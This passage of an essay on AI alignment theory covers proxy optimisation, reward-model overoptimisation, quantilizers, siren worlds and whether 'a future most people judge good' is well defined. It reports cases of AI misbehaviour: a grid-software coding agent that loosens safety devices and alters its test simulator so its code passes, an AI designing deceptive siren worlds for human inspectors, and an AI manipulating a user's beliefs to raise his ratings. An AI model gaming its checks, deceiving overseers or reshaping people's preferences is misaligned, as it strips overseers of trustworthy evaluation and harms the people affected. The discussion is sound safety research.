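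Even so, the service ends with 71 percent of the best possible value, which is not catastrophic. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem, Theorem 2, describes when the loss has no limit. Suppose that for every number $u$, the possible states with a utility of at least $u$ form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad. Then, for any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it includes, and for any $u$, however low, complete optimisation of the proxy will eventually push the true utility down to $u$ or below if at least one attribute it leaves out can fall far enough. The theorem also shows that this harm is not guaranteed if the sets are not compact.

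A simpler budget shows why it matters how far an attribute can fall. Let there be only two attributes, with a true value of $A+C$ and the limit

$$2^A+2^C\le 8$$

The best state is $A=C=2$, with a true value of 4. An AI that cares only about $A$ lowers $C$ to free resources. If $C$ can't go below 0, the AI raises $A$ to 2.81, and the true value falls to 2.81. If $C$ can fall to −10, $A$ rises to just under 3 and the true value falls to about −7. Lowering $C$ to −100 raises $A$ by less than 0.0002 more and takes the true value to about −97. Because $A$ gets closer to 3 without ever reaching it, the AI always has a reason to lower $C$ further.

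Some things that people value have an obvious minimum. For example, a recommender can't show less variety than one video on repeat. Other things people value, such as freedom from suffering, may have no minimum, since it is hard to say what the greatest possible amount of suffering would be. The theorem therefore gives a good reason to fear unlimited losses from an AI that ignores suffering, but a much weaker reason if the AI ignores variety.

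Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that must leave the neglected attributes as they are. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, so the robot can't do harm. But this constraint would make the recommender in the table useless. It has already spent its whole budget, so it can't raise $A+B$ while keeping $C$ and $D$ at 7. It is also hard to tell a robot to leave something alone when nobody has thought to mention it.

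### Caring about everything in the wrong proportions

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives familiar examples of proxies, such as judging health by step counts and research by citation counts. Cross and colleagues report that Neth praises Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result but objects that they consider too few kinds of proxy. A proxy might respond to everything people value and still be too simple.

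Cross and colleagues therefore study an AI whose value function rises with every attribute people value, but may trade one against another at the wrong rate. They call this function a tradeoff proxy. If the AI optimises it without limit, it ends up on the frontier, where no attribute can improve unless another gets worse. Parts of the frontier can still be awful. If the possible combinations of attributes are bounded, a tradeoff proxy that drives human value down to some level $\eta$ or below exists exactly when some point on the frontier is worth $\eta$ or less. In their example, the value function of an AI running a restaurant rewards both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction, but the AI may sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible.

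In the recommender example, the worst point on the frontier has $A=10$ and the other three attributes at zero, for a true value of 10. So an AI that gives even slight weight to all four attributes can't lose more than half of the best possible value. The table shows the results of optimising several proxies without limit. In the last column, the true value is the product $A\times B\times C\times D$ instead of the sum.

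| What the AI maximises | Share of the best value if attributes add | Share if attributes multiply |
|---|---|---|
| $A+B+C+D$ | 100% | 100% |
| $2A+B+C+D$ | 94% | 65% |
| $A+B+C$ | 87% | 0% |
| $A+B$ | 71% | 0% |
| $10A+B+C+D$ | 64% | 1.5% |
| $A$ | 50% | 0% |

If total value is the sum of the attributes, an AI can give one of them twice its proper weight and lose only 6 percent of the value. Leaving one out does less damage than giving another ten times its proper weight. But if total value is the product of the attributes, as in Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model, the AI must include every attribute and weight each one fairly accurately. The dispute about fragility is therefore partly about how human values combine, which facts about AI cannot settle.

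### Harmful values that pass a test

Developers can't see directly how much weight an AI gives to diversity and well-being, so they have to test it. Cross and colleagues ask which tests would rule out every catastrophic value function, meaning one that drives human value to its minimum as optimisation increases, whatever optimisation method the AI uses.

One test limits how often the AI is wrong. It allows the AI to disagree with people about at most a fraction $\beta$ of a finite set of states. If people regard no state as perfect, a catastrophic value function can pass whenever

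$$\beta\ge\frac{1}{|X|}$$

where $|X|$ is the number of states. A single error is enough, because it might be the one that gives the worst state the highest value. In the railway example, $1/|X|$ is a quarter. In a yard with 40 switches it is less than one in a trillion. The only test of this kind that excludes every catastrophe is one that only the exact human value function can pass.

The result is less severe if people regard several states as perfect and give the states at least three different values in all. A catastrophic AI must then be wrong about every perfect state as well as the worst one, so the condition becomes

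$$\beta\ge\frac{|X_{f=1}|+1}{|X|}$$

where $|X_{f=1}|$ is the number of perfect states. If a thousand out of a million states are perfect, an AI with up to a thousand errors can't be catastrophic in this sense. It could still do harm, since the definition covers only value functions that lead to the worst outcome under every method of optimisation.

The other test applies to a world that varies continuously, such as one described by the positions of atoms in a box. Developers sample states at random and allow the AI to be wrong by more than $\alpha$ with a probability of less than $\beta$. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic value function can pass however small $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are. They take the human value function and add a spike at the worst possible state, so that the AI ranks this state highest, and they make the spike too narrow for the test to detect. If the spike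 covers a millionth of the states that developers sample from, the developers would need about three million samples for a 95 percent chance of hitting it.

These theorems prove that harmful value functions exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the spike is "not particularly natural". One could similarly prove that a driving test can pass someone who drives flawlessly except on one street, where they aim at pedestrians. We don't worry about such drivers because human minds hardly ever work that way. To say how likely a catastrophic AI is, we would need to know which value functions training tends to produce. Assuming that simpler functions are more likely isn't enough, because, as Cross and colleagues point out, one can make the probability of a given function as large or small as one likes by choosing a different computer language in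 which to measure simplicity.

Sampling states can't rule out spikes in an AI's values, even if those values change smoothly from one state to the next. Smoothness helps in a world with one or two dimensions. In a world with 100, a cube that covers a fifth of the range of every dimension fills only about one part in $10^{70}$ of the space, so random sampling would never find even a broad, gentle hill. The real world has vastly more than 100 dimensions, so developers need some other reason to think that the AI has learned the right concepts.

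*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) suggests a way to look for such a reason. Developers would use a family of proxies instead of one, each with its own data and threshold for acceptable loss. They would train the AI on some and test it on others it had never seen. The AI would probably pass if it had learned what people wanted, but not if it had only learned to satisfy the training proxies. Passing would be better evidence than success on more examples of the same proxy, but developers can test only on proxies they have thought of.

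### What happens when models over-optimise

Goodhart's law predicts some harm even without any spikes in the AI's errors. Suppose an AI chooses between a thousand plans whose true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and its errors in estimating those values follow another bell curve of the same width. The plan it rates highest will have a true value of about 2.3 on average, while the best plan has about 3.2. With a million plans, the figures are 3.4 and 4.9. The wider search increases the gap between the chosen plan and the best one, but people still gain because the chosen plan is better than before.

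If most of the errors are small but a few are gigantic, the plan that looks best will usually be one with a gigantic error, and its true value will be ordinary. In 2024 Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso studied these heavy-tailed errors in language models and found that penalising a model for moving away from its original behaviour doesn't solve the problem.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train a language model to score highly on it. In their experiments, the researchers used a "gold" reward model to represent people's real preferences and optimised the language model against a less accurate proxy. As training went on, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

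For models trained by reinforcement learning, the gold score follows the law

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from its original behaviour. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data behind it. The score peaks at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to its starting level at $e\,d^*$. So if the law holds that far, a model uses up the whole benefit when its KL divergence reaches $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the best amount. This is true whatever the constants are.

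Gao and colleagues' larger language models gained less from optimisation than smaller ones, but over-optimised by about the same amount. Penalising KL divergence from the starting model did not measurably change the gold score at a given divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same law fits methods that use no separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

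These results confirm that a proxy can do harm long before an AI becomes a superintelligence. But they also show that optimising an imperfect proxy is useful at first, and that the decline afterwards is gradual. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) accordingly treats the amount of optimisation as something developers should set according to how many human comparisons they have collected. We can't infer much from these experiments about what happens when a far more capable AI can act in the world, since the only harm these models could do was to write worse answers.

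### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers very capable AI with objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the AI brings them about. In one example, a utility company puts a coding agent in charge of an electricity grid's software and rewards it for having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages happen because safety devices shut equipment down, so the agent loosens the devices' settings. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The company could forbid both tricks once it knew about them, but there are too many possible tricks to forbid them all in advance.

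An incompetent agent would be safe here, since it couldn't get its code accepted. To find out how much a competent one must know about people's wishes, Marklund and colleagues define three quantities:

- $V^\dagger$ is the safety threshold. An expected value below it counts as a catastrophe.
- $b$ is a baseline, the average result of maximising an objective that contains no information about what people want, plus half the standard deviation.
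- $p$ is attainability, the highest chance that a capable AI could bring about any particular outcome if it tried, before anyone knows what the world will allow.

If the AI's expected performance reaches the threshold, then the number of bits of information that its objective contains about people's true preferences is at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\left[V^\dagger\log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{b}+(1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-b}\right]$$

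The bracket reflects how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. The factor $1/p$ appears because a safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the objective has to identify others to fall back on. If each safe outcome has a one in a billion chance of being possible, the objective has to identify about a billion of them.

Let the threshold be 0.5, the baseline 0.01 and the attainability one in a billion. The bracket is then

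$$0.5\log_2 50+0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99}\approx 2.82-0.49=2.33$$

and the objective needs about 2.3 billion bits. One comparison between two options gives at most one bit, so people would have to make at least 2.3 billion comparisons. That is a lot of work, but it is less than one comparison for each person alive, and the answers would fit into 300 megabytes.

The result depends enormously on attainability and hardly at all on the baseline:

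| Baseline | Attainability | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | one in a thousand | 2,300 |
| 0.2 | one in a billion | 320 million |
| 0.01 | one in a billion | 2.3 billion |
| $10^{-100}$ | one in a billion | 165 billion |
| 0.01 | one in a million billion | 2.3 million billion |

Marklund and colleagues suggest that the real figure for a coding agent might be millions or billions of terabytes, because specifying even one outcome could take terabytes. But identifying a safe outcome can take far less information than describing it completely. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about ten bits are enough, however long the full description is. For the bracket to reach a terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, the baseline would have to be about 1 divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion, which would mean that almost nothing that could happen would have any value.

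The theorem also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the others, so learning that people dislike one blackout gives no information about whether they would dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, but the values of different groups are independent. The bound is the same except that $p$ is now the chance that the AI can reach some outcome in the group. They argue that similar outcomes will tend to be possible or impossible together, in which case grouping them doesn't help.

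The bound depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose a group contains a billion outcomes, each with a one in a billion chance of being possible. If either all of them are possible or none are, the objective still needs 2.3 billion bits. If their chances are independent, the AI can reach at least one of them 63 percent of the time, and the bound falls to 3.7 bits. The figure for a real task must lie somewhere between these two. A goal such as "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt" covers a huge variety of outcomes, and a capable agent could nearly always reach one of them.

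So the theorem describes precisely how a catastrophe could happen, but it gives no reliable estimate of how much information a safe objective needs. It still correctly implies that an AI that can reach more kinds of outcome needs to know more about which of them are bad.

### Stopping early

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". Their baseline is the best performance that anyone could achieve without information about the world or people's wishes. If the designers can communicate any information at all, however little, there is some proxy and some positive amount of optimisation pressure with which the AI does better than this baseline. The result requires only that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others, since otherwise the AI would gain nothing by choosing among them.

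The cleaning robot's owner, for example, gains from a little optimisation but is worse off than at the start once the optimising power $k$ is slightly above 5. The theorem shows only that a suitable proxy and amount of pressure exist. The improvement may be tiny, and designers who don't know the true value function can't tell when to stop.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a design that limits optimisation in a way that designers can calculate. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a formal version of satisficing. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of fairly safe actions, such as those a person might take in the same job. It ranks them by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. With $q=1$ it copies people, and as $q$ approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser.

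Let $D(a)$ be the probability that a person would take action $a$, and $Q(a)$ the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Restricting the choice to the top tenth makes each of the remaining actions ten times as likely, and in general

$$Q(a)\le\frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Now let $c(a)\ge 0$ be the harm an action does that the proxy fails to count. The expected harm is

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

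A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth of actions does at most ten times as much hidden harm as people do, and one that picks from the top hundredth does at most a hundred times as much. This holds even if the designers don't know which actions are harmful.

Suppose one action in a million that people take leads to a disaster. The proxy is otherwise accurate, and its scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A disaster costs 10,000 on the same scale. If the proxy happens to rank the disastrous action highest, a maximiser will choose it every time. The quantilizer does much better:

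| $q$ | Average proxy score | Chance of disaster, at most | Expected value, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.65 |
| 0.03 | 2.27 | 1 in 33,000 | 1.93 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 | −6.63 |

The guarantee is best at a moderate $q$, because as $q$ falls the score rises slowly while the risk rises in proportion to $1/q$. It requires that people's ordinary behaviour be safe on average, not that the proxy be nearly right about every state, and the first condition is easier to check.

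A quantilizer never does anything that people would never do, but much of the appeal of superintelligence is that it might do such things. The guarantee weakens when the AI makes many decisions. If it picks each of ten steps from the top tenth, a particular sequence of steps can become $10^{10}$ times as likely as it would be for a person. A plan that people would stumble on once in ten billion attempts could then become certain. MIRI notes that Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have extremely good or bad results.

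Carey (2019) works out when the guarantee applies in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* If the amount of good that the proxy fails to count is limited, no strategy offers a better guarantee than a quantilizer. If the uncounted good and the uncounted harm are both unlimited, only copying people offers any guarantee. People's behaviour might look harmless on average because great benefits from some actions offset great harm from others, and a quantilizer could select just the harmful actions.

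Carey also tried quantilizers on three simple games with misleading proxies. In one, the AI was supposed to make a figure hop forwards, but its proxy rewarded leaning forwards, so the maximiser made the figure lean until it fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximiser in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, and only when $q$ was 0.01. They did slightly worse than imitation in the other two, one of which was pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. One problem is that a real quantilizer has to learn the top fraction of human behaviour from limited examples, and learns it imperfectly.

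### When good enough requires perfection

When an AI has a fixed objective and unlimited power to pursue it, the result will be good enough only if the AI rates at least one acceptable state above every unacceptable state it can reach. Even at this limit of optimisation, the requirement is far weaker than sharing human values exactly. The AI can rank the acceptable states in the wrong order, and likewise the unacceptable ones, and it can misjudge by any amount how much better one state is than another.

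A single unacceptable state in the wrong place can ruin both good-enough and perfect alignment. If developers can only count errors in a sample of states, they can't rule out such a state without ruling out every error. Good-enough alignment is then as hard to guarantee as perfect alignment, though not necessarily as hard to achieve. It also moves closer to perfect alignment if human values multiply, if neglected values can fall without limit, or if few futures are acceptable.

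Good-enough and perfect alignment remain very different targets if many futures are acceptable, if values add up and have floors, or if something limits the AI's optimisation or the states it can reach. They may also remain different if the AI does not judge its actions by their outcomes. Marklund and colleagues exclude objectives that evaluate actions directly, such as imitating people, and Carlsmith's prohibitions also evaluate actions directly. None of these theorems shows that an AI must follow instructions perfectly to be safe.

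Keeping optimisation limited may be harder than the mathematics suggests, because stronger optimisation looks better until it fails. A company that lowered $q$ from 0.03 to 0.001 in the example above would raise its average score by almost half, and would make about a thousand decisions, on average, before the first disaster.

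## Whether "a future most people judge good" has a definite meaning

The room for error in good-enough alignment depends on how many futures are acceptable, so estimating it requires a standard for which futures count. If that standard is majority approval, someone has to decide which people judge, when they judge, what they know, what they compare the future with, how many of them must approve, and how badly people outside the majority may fare.

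### Six choices

Each of these choices can reverse the verdict on some future, as the invented cases in this table show.

| Choice | Future | Passes if | Fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Nine billion contented humans live off the work of a trillion conscious programs that would rather stop | Only humans count | The programs count too |
| When they judge | Machines do all paid work, and people born later can't imagine wanting a job | People judge it in 2100 | People judge it now and want to keep working |
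| What they know | Life is free and peaceful, but an AI secretly decides who wins elections | The judges know only what the citizens know | The judges know about the elections |
| What they compare it with | Everyone lives as well as a typical Dane did in 2026, and no better | They compare it with the world of 2026 | They compare it with a future in which AI also cured cancer |
| How large a majority | 58 percent approve | More than half is enough | It takes two-thirds |
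| How the minority fares | 97 percent live splendidly, and 3 percent work in mines under guard | Only the count matters | Nobody may be a slave |

The size of the majority is the easiest question to settle, because people can agree on a figure in advance. It also matters where the majority lives, since a future that 80 percent of humanity judges good could still appal nearly everyone in Bolivia.

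Deciding who judges is much harder, because a powerful AI can affect who exists. If only a future's inhabitants judge it, an AI could pass by killing everybody except a hundred enthusiasts, or by replacing humanity with people designed to love the result. If it killed everyone, nobody would be left to disapprove. Counting only people alive today prevents these outcomes from passing that way, but would let them use up resources that later generations need. Requiring both groups to approve rules out the massacre, but also rules out any future that only one group likes, such as the one without jobs.

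Digital beings make the problem worse. The 67 experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gave a median probability of 90 percent that conscious computer systems are possible in principle. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that some such beings might run for a single task and then shut down. If every conscious program had a vote, a company could win a majority by starting ten billion copies of one just before the poll. But excluding all of them would let humans approve a future in which a trillion digital minds were miserable.

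A judgment made in 2100 would come too late to guide developers. Großmann compares alignment with the law of negligence, in which courts ask what someone could have known at the time and don't infer carelessness from a bad result. One could similarly let the people living in a future decide whether it is good, but judge the developers by whether they had strong evidence beforehand that those people would approve.

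Judging a future good is also different from enjoying it. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* draws on a 2022 study by Caviola and colleagues, in which people judging populations of happy and unhappy individuals gave somewhat more weight, on average, to the unhappy ones. The paper concludes that popular opinion implies a priority on avoiding futures with large numbers of miserable beings. If so, many people might reject a future like the one with the mines even if they were sure of being among the 97 percent.

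### Popular parts and an unpopular whole

Asking people about an entire future is hard, so developers might ask about its main features one at a time. Suppose a future has three main features: machines do all the work, AI judges replace human ones, and people live for 500 years. Anna, Ben and Chloe, who couldn't agree about their valley, each like two of these features and find the third intolerable.

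| | Machines do all the work | AI judges | 500-year lives | The whole future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Result | 2–1 for | 2–1 for | 2–1 for | 3–0 against |

Each feature wins its vote, but nobody approves of a future with all three. If all three people are content with the world as it is, a future with one of the features has two supporters, a future with any two has one, and a future with all three has none. If an AI held a vote on each change and made every change that won, each change would leave the future with one fewer supporter.

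The gap can widen as the number of features grows. If a future has ten features and a different tenth of the population can't stand each one, every feature has 90 percent support but nobody supports the whole future. Real objections usually overlap more than this. If they are independent, about 35 percent of people will accept all ten features. If the same tenth of the population objects to every feature, 90 percent will accept all ten.

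This all assumes that one intolerable feature is enough to make someone reject a future. If Anna only slightly dislikes a life without work, she may accept it in return for four extra centuries, and a vote on the whole future could have the opposite result. Asking people about each feature separately wouldn't reveal this, so "a future most people judge good" has to refer to judgements of whole futures.

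### Counting approvals

If people can give each whole future a yes or a no, a simple rule is to accept any future that at least 60 percent of them approve of. This avoids the cycle of majorities in the valley example. If Anna, Ben and Chloe each approved of every option for which their invented strength of preference was at least 5, the forest and the farm would each get two of the three approvals and pass, while the town would get one and fail.

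Arrow's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it concerns procedures that use only people's rankings, and an approval also shows where a person draws the line between good and bad. But the result depends on where people draw that line. If each owner approved only of their favourite option, nothing would pass.

A yes or a no also leaves out how strongly people object. Say that 100 people give two futures marks out of ten, and again approve of anything with at least 5:

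- In one future, 60 people give it a 6, and the other 40, whose lives are unbearable, give it a 0.
- In the other, 55 people give it a 10 and 45 give it a 4.

The 60 percent rule accepts the future with 40 unbearable lives, which has an average mark of 3.6, and rejects the one with an average of 7.3.

Adding up the marks would avoid this mistake but bring back the problem of comparing one person's numbers with another's. Setting a limit on how badly anyone may fare is easier, because people who can't say whether Chloe loves towns more than Anna loves forests can still tell that a slave in a mine is worse off than a commuter on a slow train. Approval combined with such a limit is a workable rule, though it is stricter than majority approval alone.

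### Futures that only look good

Approval is good evidence about a future only if people approve of it because it is good. In 2014 Stuart Armstrong imagined a superintelligent AI that is secretly malicious but can only design future worlds and show them to people. If they approve of a world, it comes about exactly as designed. The AI would look for what Armstrong calls a siren world, which people find irresistible but which contains as much hidden misery as possible.

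People would inspect the world before agreeing to it, but a universe is too complicated to inspect fully, so the AI would have plenty of places to hide the misery. The AI could also exploit the inspectors' minds. In one of Armstrong's scenarios, the world looks strange and frightening at first, but the inspector gradually seems to learn from it what a worthwhile life is, and gets a satisfying answer to every doubt.

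Even without a malicious AI, a search for the world that scores best on inspection could find a siren world, if siren worlds are possible. Genuinely good worlds may outnumber them, since it should be easier to make people happy than to make them miserable and hide it. But Armstrong argues that the highest scores would still go to "marketing worlds", which do whatever it takes to seem good. For example, puppets that an AI can make display any emotion will do better on any test of apparent happiness than happy people who live as they please under another AI's care. Adding more tests doesn't help if the search takes them into account, because it will find a world that passes those as well.

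Armstrong proposes searching less hard, for example by choosing at random among the worlds that people find acceptable, much as a quantilizer does with actions. Some invented numbers show why this could work. Suppose one possible world in a billion is good and passes inspection, and one in a million billion is a siren world that scores higher than any good one. A world picked at random from those that pass is a siren world about one time in a million. A search that takes the highest scorer out of a trillion worlds will have about a thousand good ones to choose from and a 0.1 percent chance of choosing a siren world. If it takes the highest scorer out of ten million billion, it will almost certainly choose a siren world.

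This is a good argument for the modest target, because an AI that settles for a future people judge good is less likely to fool them than one that looks for the future they would judge best. But, as one of Armstrong's readers objected, lowering the standard does nothing to improve the things people can't see when they judge, so someone has to aim for those too.

Random choice is also safe only if nobody has picked the candidate futures to please the inspectors. Armstrong suggests limiting the search to the possible results of 25 real yes-or-no decisions, which gives about 33 million futures. He adds that these decisions must not include switching on an AI that tries to win the inspectors' approval. Developers who train AI on people's approval may find that condition hard to meet.

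### Judges whom the AI has changed

An AI could also win approval by changing the people who give it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whom an AI can expose to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later exposure at 100. If the AI adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total is −100 after one exposure, 0 after two and 800 after ten. An AI that maximizes this total and plans far enough ahead will therefore make Bob a conspiracy theorist.

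Most models of AI training give a person one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues give the person a different one, $R_\theta$, for each state of mind $\theta$. In their example, Bob initially wants the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them, but once he believes them he wants it always to show them, even if he stops believing. No policy is best by both standards, and the reward values alone don't determine which standard should count. The same values would also describe an AI that does Bob a favour by offering him exercise classes that he dreads until he becomes fit.

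Carroll and colleagues note that the same model could describe the changing preferences of a whole society. If the judges in 2100 are people whom AI has taught, entertained and advised since childhood, their approval may show mainly that the AI is persuasive. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for deciding which preferences should count and find that each one either encourages undesirable influence in some cases or is so cautious that the AI can do very little.

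### Present values, uninfluenced values and reflection

One response is to judge the future by the values people hold now. This preserves present mistakes and can also lead to results that people later hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. An AI could motivate him, but he will hate being a poet once he becomes one. Judged by his present ambition, the AI should make him a poet and keep him at it, however unhappy he becomes. Similarly, people could vote for a heroic future on Mars that their grandchildren find unbearable.

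Another response is to use the values people would have had if the AI had left them alone. This protects Bob, who would never have become a believer, but not Derek, who would have gone on dreaming about poetry. Under his uninfluenced values, the AI should still make him a poet. The standard also disregards values formed through good influence, though people use tutors and therapists because they want to change. It becomes harder to apply as time passes. After several generations with AI, most of the people alive would never have been born in a world without it, so they have no uninfluenced values to use.

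Informed reflection looks more promising. On this standard, a future is good if most people would approve of it after learning the facts and thinking carefully, which would expose both the fixed elections and the siren world. Carlsmith has examined the idea for a single person, and he doubts that it gives one authoritative answer.

No human brain could hold all the facts about a universe, so Carlsmith imagines a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This version recommends a universe full of light bouncing between tiny machines that act as mirrors. It can't explain the appeal, except to say that it is a bit like happiness. When asked whether the mirrors are conscious, it says the closest short answer is no. Carlsmith could choose a world of happy puppies instead. His informed self may have discovered something precious, or become so alien that he has no reason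 to share its opinion.

Different routes to full information could also produce different values. A novel that turns its readers into egoists might give them an insight or brainwash them, and either way they will call it an insight. Carlsmith can't choose a route by asking which one leads to the truth, because on this view the right kind of reflection makes an answer true. He could use the method of reflection he favours now, but he may be undecided or mistaken. If he uses the method he would favour after reflecting, almost any method could qualify, since even brainwashing can make someone approve of brainwashing.

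For humanity as a whole, somebody would also have to decide whether people reflect alone or together, and whose arguments they hear first. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition settles the first question by stipulating that people would grow up further together.

Carlsmith still sees a use for reflection. His many possible wiser selves may disagree about the mirrors, but hardly any of them will want to eat as many bricks as possible, so he can safely avoid that. He would treat them as advisers whom he is free to ignore. One of his readers added that people with firm convictions have more to lose than undecided people when they defer to an imagined future self. A devout person may well feel this on hearing that an idealised version of them has approved of a world without religion.

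Reflection is therefore most useful for correcting plain mistakes. For example, most people would withdraw their approval under almost any method of reflection if they learned that an AI was choosing their governments. Reflection is much less useful when people have to form new values about something they can barely imagine.

### What researchers have asked people

The largest study of people's wishes is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. During one week in December 2025, an AI interviewer asked 80,508 users of the company's chatbot Claude, in 159 countries, what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. About 19 percent mainly wanted to do better work, 14 percent wanted personal growth or wellbeing, and another 14 percent wanted help organising their lives. Only 9 percent put solving society's problems first. The most common worry was unreliable answers (27 percent),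 followed by jobs and the economy (22 percent) and the loss of human autonomy (22 percent).

All of these people already used an AI product and volunteered to talk about it. Many began by asking for productivity, but when the interviewer asked what they hoped this would make possible, they talked about things like time with their families. Careful reflection might change their answers much more than that one follow-up question did. The answers also don't show what anyone would think of a world in which everyone's wish came true. Some wishes may conflict, as when two rival shopkeepers each want AI that helps them win the other's customers.

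*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses people's own descriptions of how AI should behave, taken from the PRISM survey. The answers averaged 40 words, and the median participant spent 13 minutes on about 20 questions. The paper sensibly treats the answers as the first things that came to mind.

Opinion polls mostly measure hopes and fears. Ipsos (2026) found that excitement and nervousness about AI are about equally common across 32 countries, and that more people now feel both. In June, GZERO Media (2026) reported a poll that found widespread fear of job losses, misuse and AI taking control, with a growing gap between countries. More than 80 percent of respondents in China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but they don't necessarily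 think the change will be good.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes a survey that came closer to the question. Its 1,041 participants in 64 countries compared two sketches of a society in which AI handles most tasks. In one, everyone has a guaranteed job with shorter hours and better conditions. In the other, everyone has a guaranteed income and work is no longer central. Participants preferred the guaranteed job by 52 percent to 39 overall, and by 47 to 41 in North America. They disagreed more sharply about the reasons. About 75 percent of participants in Indonesia, but 10 percent of Buddhist participants, agreed that a guaranteed income would breed laziness and decadence.

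Someone could prefer one society to another and still dislike both, so preferring a society is not the same as judging it good. The survey answers also depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked what people would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57 percent chose free public services and 10 percent chose cash. When they asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67 percent chose cash and 9 percent chose government grants or better public services. The researchers suspect that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them. If so, whether most people judge a future with excellent public services good might depend on whether they were told who ran the services.

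The Collective Intelligence Project does not present the survey as a representative poll, because the participants came from an online recruitment platform and two-thirds were under 35. The survey was the eighth round of a series. The first seven rounds involved more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, according to the *2025 Global Dialogues Index*. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* describes a round about AI agents, in which people seemed willing to use agents as long as human judgement, transparency and a way to seek redress remained.

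Deliberation gives people more time to learn and argue. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports on 40 citizens in French-speaking Switzerland who met in November 2025 and produced 20 proposals, and on a survey of 734 residents. The citizens did not judge a whole future, however.

The best evidence about what kinds of society people want comes from research unrelated to AI. *Profiles of an Ideal Society* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2022) found that most people in samples from Australia, China, the United Kingdom and the United States favoured one of four utopias, labelled Modern Green, Primitivist, Futurist and Religious. All four appeared across the countries, though in different proportions. It is encouraging that the number is small enough to be manageable. But many people who long for a primitive society would presumably hate a futuristic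 one, so a future with room for several kinds of society probably has a better chance of majority approval than any one of the four.

The Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence survey* asks about whole futures with advanced AI. Respondents choose among 12 scenarios from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. Anyone can answer online, so the results can't represent the public. *Call for submissions choice of futures survey questions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that many surveys cover single issues and proposes one on how people make trade-offs between competing goals and risks.

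None of these studies gave a representative sample of humanity a detailed description of a whole future, including its drawbacks, and asked whether it was good. They suggest that people in many countries value useful work, good public services and human control over AI. Each of these could be popular even if a future that combined them was not, as in the example of Anna, Ben and Chloe.

### Vague, ambiguous or incoherent

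A word is vague if it has borderline cases, as "bald" does, and ambiguous if it has several meanings, as "bank" does. A target is incoherent if nothing could meet it, such as drawing a round square. "A future most people judge good" is ambiguous until somebody makes the six choices, and it remains vague after that because people will be unable to decide whether some futures are good. Neither problem makes it incoherent. People can pursue a vague target, as doctors do when they try to make their patients healthy without knowing exactly where health ends.

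Some versions of the target fail completely. One requires a future to beat every alternative in a majority vote, which no future does in a case like the valley. Another requires only that the future please people whom the AI has been free to reshape, so almost any future qualifies.

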